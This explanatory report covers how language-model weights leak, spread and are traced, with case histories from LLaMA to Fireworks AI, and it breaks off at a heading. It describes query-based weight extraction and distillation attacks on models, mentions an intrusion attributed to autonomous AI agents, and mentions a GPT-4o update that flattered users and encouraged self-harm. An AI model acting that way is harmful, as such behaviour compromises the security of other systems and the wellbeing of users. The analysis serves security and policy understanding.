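# Leaked language-model weights, underground sales and the intellectual property at stake

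## What model weights are and how they can be taken

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that start as random values and that training adjusts repeatedly until the predictions are good. The weights, which mean nothing individually, together determine how the model turns an input into an output. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* reprints, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training", and engineers use "parameter" and "weight" more or less interchangeably.

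A model's weights are stored in one or more files, which can be copied like any others. Anyone who obtains a copy has the model, and the developer cannot take it back. The American policy research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the strongest models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral.

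### Why training costs so much and copying so little

LLaMA is a useful example of what training a model requires because Meta published the figures. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report training the largest version, with 65.2 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The run used 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors for about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. Earlier experiments and salaries added to the cost. Commercial models cost more. RAND cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

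RAND singles out the weights because they are the product of all this spending. Someone who copies them doesn't need the data, processors and training know-how required to reproduce them.

The size of the copy follows from one multiplication. Mistral gives it in its *Concept Deep Dive* on storage formats, and so does Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication* (2022), from the company that runs a large public site for sharing models:

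size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. A model with 65 billion parameters then takes up 130 GB, which a one-gigabit-per-second office connection can transfer in about 17 minutes. At 4 bits per parameter, the same weights take up about 33 GB and fit on a cheap memory stick.

The smaller file is a quantised copy. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarser scale. In Hugging Face's example, 8-bit storage turns 0.3 into the whole number 38, which converts back to 0.2992. These errors are tiny but can accumulate from layer to layer. Even so, Mistral reports little or no loss of quality at 8 bits, and heavy damage to most models only below 4 bits. Someone sharing a leaked model can therefore cut the download to about a quarter of its original size and keep most of the quality.

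Actual file sizes differ slightly. A README in Debian's software archive, for a program that runs models on ordinary computers, lists the 65B model at 120 GB in its original form and 38.5 GB at 4 bits. The original is probably listed at 120 GB rather than 130 GB because many computers count in binary gigabytes, and 130 billion bytes is 121 of those. A quantised file also has to store the scaling factors that undo the rounding, which makes it larger.

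The open-weight models of 2026 are far bigger than LLaMA. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* (2026) gives that model's size in its headline. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, does the same for Mistral's, and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports 2.8 trillion parameters for the Beijing company's release. The formula gives these sizes, though an actual download depends on the precision the developer chose:

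| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | 408 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB |

According to RAND, the large size of the weights helps defenders somewhat, because a transfer of several terabytes is easier to notice and block. Sending a model the size of Kimi K3, stored at 16 bits per weight, over that same office connection would take more than twelve hours.

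### What else a holder needs

Weights work only with an architecture, which is the layout of a model's layers and the mathematical operations inside each one. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide for programmers, calls the architecture the skeleton and the weights a checkpoint for that skeleton. An architecture without trained weights starts from random numbers and produces nothing meaningful.

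Needing to know a model's architecture is a weak barrier to a thief. The LLaMA paper lists the main dimensions of its largest version (80 layers, 64 attention heads, an internal width of 8,192) in one row of a table. RAND considers architecture harder to protect than weights, because many staff need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief might also infer it from the weights themselves. The index that accompanies a large model on Hugging Face lists every block of numbers by name and layer.

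The holder also needs the tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The weights are trained for one numbering, so a different one turns the model's input into gibberish. Tokenizer files are small and usually come with the weights.

Hardware is the main expense. To run at a reasonable speed, a model has to be held in fast memory, so a 130 GB file needs about 130 GB of it. In 2022 Hugging Face estimated that BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, needed eight A100 processors at about $15,000 each, or $120,000 in total. Rounding the weights to 8 bits reduced this to four processors, while further training of the same model took 72. Touvron and colleagues ran the much smaller 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a single processor. Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the amount of calculation,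 but the rest must still be accessible to the processor. The Free Press Journal headline presents it as a model for Mac Studio desktop computers.

A thief without the hardware to run a stolen model can rent some. RAND put the computing cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens.

### What "leak" means for open, gated and closed models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, after which RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies. Such a model can leak only before its release, or in a version the developer meant to keep private. A company that uses the published weights in ways the licence forbids has broken the licence, but this isn't a leak.

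In a gated release, such as LLaMA's, the developer gives the weights to approved applicants under a licence. Each recipient then has a complete copy, so the weights stay secret only if every recipient keeps them secure. A leak from such a release usually means that a recipient, or someone with access to a recipient's computers, passed the file on.

The weights of a closed model stay with the developer. Customers send text to the developer's servers through an API (an interface that other software can connect to) and get text back. These weights leak only if an insider takes them, an intruder breaks in, or someone mistakenly puts the file where outsiders can get it.

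Developers have controls over closed models that they lose when the weights leak. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If a closed model leaks, the developer cannot withdraw the leaked copies either, and the developer's customer checks, misuse monitoring and any server-side filters do not apply to them.

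### Five losses that headlines run together

News reports use "stolen AI model" for at least five kinds of event. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the taker still has after the owner changes every password.

| What got out | What the taker can do | Can the owner cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, alter it and pass it on, indefinitely | No |
| Source code | Study the methods, look for security holes, build something similar | No, though the owner can fix the holes and replace any exposed keys |
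| Training data | Train a new model, given enough processors; read any private material | No |
| Access (an account, key or server) | Use the model at someone else's expense | Yes |
| Abilities, by distillation | Run a separate model that imitates some of the original's skills | Only the supply of further answers |

The source code that defines a model specifies its architecture but does not contain its trained weights, which are the expensive part. A thief who takes only the code gets a model with random weights, so the theft is often less serious than it sounds. The damage comes from what the code reveals about the company's methods and the weak points in its systems.

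Training data is bulky and, for many models, not very secret. LLaMA's training data took up about 4.7 TB, roughly 36 times the size of the 65B model's weights, and Meta took all of it from publicly available sources. RAND notes that developers often scrape their data from the web or buy it from brokers who can sell it to others. A thief who stole the data would still have to pay for the training run.

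These two losses overlap a little, because weights retain some of their training text, so a company that loses its weights may also expose part of its data. Ahmed and Cooper (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models (GPT-4.1, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and concluded that extraction of copyrighted training text remains a risk even with safeguards. Earlier researchers had extracted substantial amounts of such text from open-weight models.

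Stolen access is the only kind of loss the developer can end, because the weights never leave its machines. The developer can monitor traffic, spot the misuse and cancel the key, after which the thief keeps only the answers the model has already given.

In distillation, a copier with lawful or stolen access to a model collects a large number of its answers and trains another model on them. The new model has different weights but imitates the original, performing well on the tasks the copier asked about and perhaps poorly on others. Closing the copier's accounts stops the collection but does not affect a model already trained. Answers that include the original model's reasoning are especially useful for distillation, and this reasoning can also leak. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that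 let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which might make distillation cheaper.

### Recovering weights by asking questions

An attacker can also recover actual weights by querying a model as an ordinary user would, though so far this has yielded only a small part of a language model. In 2016 researchers showed that they could reconstruct simple models, such as decision trees and small neural networks, from their outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) described the first similar attack on a commercial language model.

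Their method relies on the shape of the last layer, which turns an internal list of *h* numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, but the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent directions, however many prompts a researcher sends. Counting these directions gives *h*, the width of the model. A standard matrix decomposition then gives the layer itself, up to an unknown *h* × *h* mixing matrix.

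With OpenAI's permission, the team recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For gpt-3.5-turbo they confirmed only the width, and estimated that recovering the layer would cost about $2,000 or more in queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

In LLaMA 65B, the equivalent layer holds about 262 million parameters, only 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going further, and later work has mostly examined the limits of such attacks. According to a theoretical result from 2025, an attacker could efficiently copy models with a certain mathematical structure if given the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Commercial services typically return only the top few, perhaps 5 or 20, according to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction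 under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), which calculates how much uncertainty this leaves. The review of earlier attacks in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes researchers as having recovered only "partial weights" from production language models.

Outsiders still struggle to learn even the size of closed models. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates lower bounds on size from how well a model has memorised famous texts. No published work found so far has recovered a whole production language model through queries, so for now anyone who wants a closed model's weights has to obtain the file.

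### Where the goods change hands

Reports of leaks and sales also blur the places where they happen, and the differences affect both price and cleanup.

On a public model-hosting site such as Hugging Face, uploaders have accounts, downloads are usually free, and the operator can take a file down when the owner complains. Removal stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

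Torrents have no central copy to remove. A short link or a small file describes the contents, and users' computers fetch pieces from one another, each passing on what it already has. A website can delete the link, but the download keeps working as long as the people sharing it have all the pieces between them. Torrents suit very large files because the users supply the bandwidth and the original uploader pays almost nothing.

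Underground forums are discussion boards where members trade stolen data, hijacked accounts and criminal services. Many are on the ordinary web behind a registration page, and chat channels serve the same purpose with less structure. Sellers rely on reputation and free samples, and sometimes on a moderator who holds the money until the buyer is satisfied. Until a third party has checked the goods, an advertisement shows only that someone claims to be selling them.

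A dark-web market is more like a shop, with listings, ratings and payment in cryptocurrency, and buyers can reach it only through anonymising software such as Tor. This software hides the server's location, so people can rarely complain to the hosting company, and closing the market usually takes a police operation. Journalists often write "dark web" when they mean a forum that any browser can open.

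Secret weights are hard to sell in any of these places because the file keeps its price only while few people have it, and the first buyer can resell it or give it away. Stolen access is easier to price by the week or the month, although it can stop working without warning. Opening a file of weights can also be risky for the buyer. Hugging Face warns that the older "pickle" format for storing weights is insecure because a file in that format can run hidden code on the computer that opens it.

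## How language-model weights have leaked

Few leaks of language-model weights are on the public record, and nobody is known to have paid for any of the files. Most appeared as free downloads on Hugging Face or on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The leaks came from a gated release that spread beyond its approved users, a customer's employee, a break-in, and uploads that went public slightly before the developer intended.

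### A gated release: LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and invited researchers to apply for the weights. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company promised to judge applications case by case and listed academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories as the intended users. It licensed the weights only for noncommercial research, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

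The weights stayed restricted for about a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent of them on 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also gives 3 March and adds that several torrents soon circulated. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday 2 March and lists only the smallest and largest of the four versions, while the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* describes the torrent as the entire package. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page, where the company publishes its code, asking it to add a torrent link.

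The leaked file was genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared it with the version Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched. Meta would not discuss the source of the leak, but said in a statement that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". That could mean that someone got approval under false pretences or that an approved researcher passed the file on. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible.

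The same safeguard failed in both cases. Meta checked applicants before they downloaded the weights, but afterwards it relied on the licence, which gave it grounds to complain about copies but didn't prevent anyone from making them.

Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak of Meta's language model the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be sending takedown requests to sites that hosted copies. On the Monday after the leak, it told Reuters that it would continue giving its models to approved researchers (Nellis, *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*).

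The leaked LLaMA files were free to download, and people who publicly supported the leak talked about access rather than profit. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped distribute the files, was excited that one version could run on a single rented processor. Di Ferrante thought open systems would keep OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only suppliers of advanced models. Neither is known to have been the original leaker, whose motive has not been established, but their comments help explain why so many people shared the files without being paid.

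The leaked model was also less convenient than a commercial chatbot. Meta had trained LLaMA to continue text but not to hold a conversation, so users had to train it further or write their prompts carefully. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. Di Ferrante's workstation had four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each. The total of 96 GB is too little for the 65B model at 16 bits, which occupies 130 GB, but enough for an 8-bit copy.

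Observers disagreed about how much harm would follow. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study claims about AI, had pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time without documented cases of it. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because its model was still fairly closed to the public but accessible to every malicious person who looked for it. He had a point, since a university that respected the licence still had to wait for approval, while anyone willing to ignore it could start downloading immediately.

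Biderman worried more about trust. She argued that companies would share less of their work if researchers ignored the terms attached to it. Meta, at least, shared more. It released Llama 2 much more widely that July, and a year later it published a far larger model for anyone to download.

### A customer's employee: miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model labelled miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. An anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it the same day. VentureBeat reported that it came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark in early tests. People guessed from its name and prompt format that it was a quantised Mistral model.

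Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the guess within days. In a post on X, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the original model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had already published, as soon as Mistral had access to its whole computing cluster. It finished the main training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked.

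Mensch's post is the only evidence for how the file leaked, and it names neither the employee nor the customer. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* recounts that some people had suspected Mistral of deliberately leaking the model, since it had recently released another one by posting a torrent. Nothing published supports that suspicion, and a company that leaked its own model for publicity would have had little reason to blame a customer.

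Mistral gave customers complete copies of the model and relied on them not to leak it. The watermark, a hidden mark in the model, could help prove where a copy came from but could not stop anyone from uploading it. Mensch also said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the employee's firm was probably one of several with a copy.

Simple arithmetic shows why this is risky. Suppose that *n* people can reach the file and that each has the same small probability *p* of leaking it, independently of the others. The probability of at least one leak is then:

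1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is, for illustration, one in a thousand, the risk of a leak is about 4 per cent with 40 people, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 95 per cent with 3,000. A developer who counts 40 customers as 40 people could therefore badly underestimate the risk, because each customer may have dozens of employees who can copy the file. In practice *p* varies between employees, and a firm can lower it by giving fewer of them access to the weights or by logging what they copy.

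Mistral responded mildly to the leak. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not ask for the file's removal. The Decoder saw no sign that the company planned to have it removed. The files were free, and neither Mensch nor the two news reports mentioned a payment.

Mistral had newer models on the way, which helped, but the old one was still valuable. The Decoder described quick tests by enthusiasts in which miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the company's strongest open-weight model, on most measures. On some, it also beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through its paid service. If the results were roughly right, anyone with suitable hardware could now run, for free, a model close to one Mistral was charging for. The company never published an estimate of lost sales.

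### A break-in: NovelAI, October 2022

The NovelAI case is older than the LLaMA leak and is the clearest example of a break-in, but it is doubtful whether it counts as a language-model leak. NovelAI, a subscription service from the American company Anlatan, began as a story-writing tool that ran on language models and added an image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, intruders broke into its systems and its source code leaked.

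Anlatan described the loss in a copyright complaint that GitHub (2022) published on 30 November. It accused a GitHub user of distributing "our model and development code" for the second time, linking to downloads of its leaked software, and copying server code from a private repository. Anlatan listed 23 further copies of the user's repository and asked GitHub to remove them all.

The word "model" most naturally refers to a file of weights, so Anlatan probably lost more than code. But it referred to only one model and did not say which. The repositories' titles refer to image generation, and the complaint does not mention the story-writing models. The complaint is therefore good evidence that Anlatan's image generator leaked, but it is no evidence either way about the company's language models, so it does not support lists that count NovelAI among language-model leaks.

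Even if the intruders did take the text models, much of what they got was already public. Anlatan had built Calliope, one of its early models, by further training a 2.7-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI had released, and it had built another, Sigurd, from EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. A thief would have gained only the results of Anlatan's further training. The company later gave away the weights of two retired text models, Genji and Snek, which NovelAI's documentation offers under open-source licences.

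The NovelAI leak was a failure of ordinary computer security, since Anlatan had not agreed to give a copy to anyone outside the company. Anlatan said the repositories aided software piracy, but it did not mention a ransom demand or a sale.

### Models that appeared days before their release

Two other leaks involved models that the developer was about to publish anyway. The evidence for both is thinner than for LLaMA or miqu.

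Meta released its Llama 3.1 405B model on 23 July 2024. The day before, according to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, someone allegedly leaked it on Hugging Face and 4chan. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* puts the download at roughly 763.84 GB. A Hugging Face page with the model had appeared earlier, apparently because its owner had not made it private in time, and then vanished.

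The size is about right for a complete copy. At 2 bytes per parameter, 405 billion parameters take up 810 billion bytes, or about 754 binary gigabytes. This fits the reports but proves little by itself, because a fake could be made the same size. No statement from Meta about the leak has turned up, and it is unclear from the reports whether the Hugging Face page belonged to Meta or to someone with early access.

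People who found the file gained very little time. Downloading it over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 18 hours, so many of them would have finished around when Meta released the weights to everyone. Meta was giving away one of the strongest models in the world. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* ranks it second of the 67 models Epoch was tracking at the time of release. Willison noted that Meta's licence now also allowed developers to use the model's answers to improve other models, which its earlier terms had forbidden.

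In the summer of 2025, an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters appeared on Hugging Face days before the company released its open-weight models. The user skadamat posted about it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *OpenAI Leaks 120B Open Model on Hugging Face*. Commenters argued over the word "leaks". One preferred "uploads", and when another suggested "accidentally reveals", the first replied "accidentally on purpose".

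OpenAI joked about the leak on its release page for the models, in a sample prompt where a user tells gpt-oss-120b that some details about it "have leaked onto the internet in the last couple days". The user asks the model to work out how many experts it has per layer. Experts are blocks within a layer, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. OpenAI thus confirmed that details had leaked, but it did not say that anyone had obtained the complete weights, and the forum thread is weak evidence that anyone did.

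OpenAI officially released the gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, said the release kept OpenAI's most valuable intellectual property secret. An early copy of gpt-oss would have contained only what OpenAI had already decided to make public.

Leaks like these do the developer little harm because it was about to publish the weights anyway. A developer that plans to publish on Tuesday and suffers a leak on Monday loses one day of exclusivity. It also loses control of the announcement, since outsiders can publish test results first, and it may lose the chance to correct a late mistake before copies spread. The harm would be much greater if the leak came months early, or if the file were a version the developer never meant to release, such as one without safety training.

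### Reports from 2025 and 2026

A short search of news reports and the web on 6 December 2026 found no further confirmed case of a developer's secret language-model weights becoming public. The search was not exhaustive, and a company that lost its weights might never announce it. The search did find one confirmed intrusion that reached model weights, and several events described in headlines as leaks that involved something else.

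On 10 November 2026, the American company Fireworks AI expanded its account of an intrusion, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reported in *警惕AI資安風險*. The company said that intruders had reached some customers' datasets, secrets and incomplete model weights, as well as billing records. This is a leak by the definition used here, because unauthorised people gained access to the weights, but it is only a partial one, and a model with many of its weights missing will not work properly. 林 does not specify what kinds of model the weights belonged to, or mention any publication or sale of them.

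Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing internal credentials, and it began telling customers the next day. At that stage it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. On 24 October, the intruders exploited a security incident at an outside cloud supplier to break into a Fireworks development machine, exposing more customer data. The company's first statement may well have been accurate when it was made, but customers learned only in November that some of their weights were involved.

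The case also involves a route that the earlier leaks lacked. Customers had entrusted the files to Fireworks, which depended on a supplier of its own, so even a customer with excellent security could have lost weights through a company it had never dealt with. 林 links the incident to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell stolen access to language models. If that is right, the intruders may have wanted free computing more than the weights.

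Hugging Face had its own intrusion in July. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents, which had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected data belonging to partners or customers. Customers also store unpublished models on Hugging Face, but the disclosure does not report the loss of any weights.

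Three reports about Anthropic in spring 2026 are easy to mistake for leaks of its Claude models:

- In March the company left draft documents about an unreleased model, later known as Claude Mythos, in an unsecured data store. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the material was early drafts of content for publication and did not involve its AI systems.
- Later that month it accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code* (2026) describes this alongside Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities, which is distillation.
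- In April a group reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, according to Fortune (2026).

The last of these resembles the miqu leak in one respect. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at those 40 companies probably had access, making a leak almost inevitable. The difference is that the group could use the model but is not reported to have held its weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out.

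### The cases side by side

| Case and date | Who held the file | What failed | Where it appeared | What the owner said | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 6 October 2022 (language models unconfirmed) | Anlatan | Security of private systems | Downloads linked from GitHub | Complained that a user was distributing its "model and development code" | None found |
| LLaMA, 3 March 2023 | Meta and approved applicants | Approval process and licence | 4chan, as a torrent | Did not deny the leak; kept its release policy | None found |
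| miqu-1-70b, about 28 January 2024 | Mistral and early-access customers | Trust in a customer's staff | Hugging Face and 4chan | Confirmed the leak; asked for attribution | None found |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 22 July 2024 (alleged) | Meta; source of the leaked copy unknown | Apparently a privacy setting | Hugging Face and 4chan | No statement found | None found |
| gpt-oss-120b, days before 5 August 2025 (full weights unconfirmed) | OpenAI | Unexplained early upload | Hugging Face | Acknowledged that "details" had leaked | None found |
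| Fireworks AI customers' models, October 2026 (incomplete weights) | Fireworks AI, on customers' behalf | Internal credentials and a cloud supplier's security | No public copy reported | Disclosed the access on 10 November | None found |

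## How leaked copies spread and how they are traced

Four weeks after the LLaMA leak, hobbyists were running the model on phones, and university researchers had turned it into two chatbots. Much of this work was legitimate, but it left copies and modified versions of the model in so many places that Meta could not realistically recover them all.

### LLaMA's first weeks in public

Hardware was the first obstacle, because even the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, took up 13.48 GB at 16 bits per weight, too much for many home graphics cards. On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on an ordinary processor. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described its aim as running the model on a MacBook at 4 bits per weight. The program did not include Meta's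 weights, so users had to supply their own copy, whether or not Meta had approved their access.

Storing the weights at 4 bits shrank the 7B model to about 4 GB. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023) lists what people then did with it. On the weekend of 11 and 12 March, Artem Andreenko ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, at ten seconds per token. On 12 March another developer released Dalai, which reduced installation to a single command. On 13 March Anish Thite ran the model on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and by 14 March someone had it running on an older Pixel at one token per second.

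That Monday, 13 March, a Stanford team also announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B that follows instructions. The team had an OpenAI model write 52,000 sample instructions and answers for less than $500, then trained LLaMA on them for three hours on eight rented processors for less than $100 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small and the developers were the judges, but it suggested that a few hundred dollars could fix LLaMA's main inconvenience.

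The Stanford team published its data and recipe but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. This had little practical effect, because anyone who had LLaMA could repeat the training. The programmer Eric Wang soon published code that could do this training "within hours" on one gaming graphics card, according to an internal Google memo that Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

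Wang's code used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Suppose that a layer contains a matrix *W* of *d* × *d* weights. LoRA learns two thin matrices, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *d*), and the adapted model uses:

*W* + *BA*

With *d* = 8,192, the width of LLaMA 65B, and *r* = 8, the correction has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 67 million in *W*. People can share the correction separately, and whoever receives it adds it to their own copy of LLaMA. A model can also take more than one correction, so one person can add conversation skills to a model that someone else has already taught to follow instructions.

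Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers, from several American universities and one in Abu Dhabi, trained LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the 13B version cost around $300 to train. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave its answers 92 per cent of ChatGPT's total score on 80 questions, though the team itself called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". (The Google memo dates Vicuna to 19 March and Gerganov's MacBook version to 18 March. The announcement and Willison's posts, written as events happened, are better evidence.)

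At first the Vicuna team published only the difference between its weights and Meta's. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns that this file "cannot be used directly" and that users must add it to the original LLaMA weights. This kept Meta's weights out of the download but provided no way to check where a user's copy of LLaMA had come from. The GitHub version history of FastChat, the project's software, shows that the team switched to complete weights on 22 June, when Vicuna was still based on the first LLaMA, and moved to Llama 2 on 1 August.

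Merging models makes their ancestry even harder to trace. A developer can average the corresponding weights of two models derived from the same ancestor, or combine some layers from one with some from the other. Averaging requires no training, and the merged model has more than one parent, any of which might descend from a leaked file.

### Descent from LLaMA does not prove use of a leaked copy

Alpaca and Vicuna were probably built from authorised copies of the weights, not leaked ones. Meta had invited academics, among others, to apply for access. Neither team said in its announcement how it obtained its copy, but the Alpaca team acted as people with approval would be expected to: it thanked Meta for releasing the weights, accepted that its own model inherited the noncommercial licence, and asked before going further.

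Examining a derivative model cannot show whether its developer started from the leaked LLaMA or the official one either, because the two matched. An investigator can show that a chatbot descends from LLaMA, but needs other evidence, such as an application record or an email, to show that its developer used the torrent. With a closed model, whose weights nobody outside the company should have, descent alone is strong evidence that somebody took them.

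### Why an owner cannot recall the file

On 20 March 2023, a contractor acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository that helped people download LLaMA. Other users had made so many copies of the repository that GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403, according to its public record of the notice (Meta, 2023). This removed many pages, but not the torrents or the copies on people's hard drives, and anyone who had finished the download could post it again.

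Leaked copies are also hard to find. A website can search for a known file by its hash, a short code computed from all the file's bytes, but changing even one weight changes the hash. Quantised, fine-tuned and merged versions all have different hashes and usually new names, so a search for the original file misses them.

The miqu leak went through the same process faster. The leaked file was a quantised copy, and within days somebody had converted it to an unquantised one and posted it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The conversion cannot restore the precision lost to rounding, but it makes the weights easier to train further. The machine-learning scientist Maxime Labonne was already predicting improved versions.

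Takedown notices have some effect on businesses, which can be located and have something to lose. According to the Google memo, prosecuting individuals was impractical, and licences restricted them less than they restricted corporations. That seems right, so an owner gains most from finding out which companies are using its model. Some will deny it, and criminals who build services on LLaMA derivatives have no reason to admit it, so the owner needs a way to identify a renamed model.

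### Comparing tokenizers, architectures and answers

The easiest check is to look at a model's tokenizer, dimensions and prompt format. In the miqu case, the prompt format suggested that the model came from Mistral, and Labonne wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized".

Clues like these can raise suspicion of copying but prove very little. Developers routinely adopt one another's published designs, and anyone can copy a prompt format or choose a suggestive name. A different tokenizer doesn't rule out copying either, since a developer can replace the original tokenizer and retrain the part of the model that depends on it.

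The next step is to compare answers, which works even when the suspect model sits behind a paid service. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short, random prompts to the suspect and to its possible parents, and record only the first token of each answer. The measure of similarity is simple:

μ = prompts on which both models give the same token ÷ total prompts

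No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models often agree. The researchers therefore also measure how well the suspect agrees with a set of control models. They identify a model as the parent only if its agreement with the suspect is significantly higher than every other model's, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The investigators tested this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test had a precision of 90 to 95 per cent, so 5 to 10 of every 100 models it flagged as derivatives were not. Its recall was 80 to 90 per cent, so it missed one or two in ten real derivatives. With more prompts, it found more derivatives but also wrongly flagged more models, because it began to detect similarities unrelated to descent. When the investigators named one suspected parent in advance, precision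 came close to 100 per cent.

These figures are good enough for screening, but they slightly overstate the method's reliability. In the larger benchmark, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. In a group with a smaller proportion of derivatives, more of the test's positive results would be false. Nikolić and colleagues also did not test the method against developers who were trying to hide a model's origin.

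A deeper problem with comparing answers is that two models can give similar answers without sharing weights. Two medical chatbots may agree because they learned from the same textbooks. Distillation also produces similar answers, as when Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's conversations, so an owner who suspects theft of the weights has to rule out distillation.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a more exact test for owners who know their own training data. A model tends to memorize text better if the text appeared late in training. If how well a suspect model has memorized text tracks the order in which the owner's model was trained on it, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the owner needs the training records and must either collect a lot of text from the suspect model or retrain a set of models for comparison. Many developers will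 not share their training data, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

### Comparing the weights

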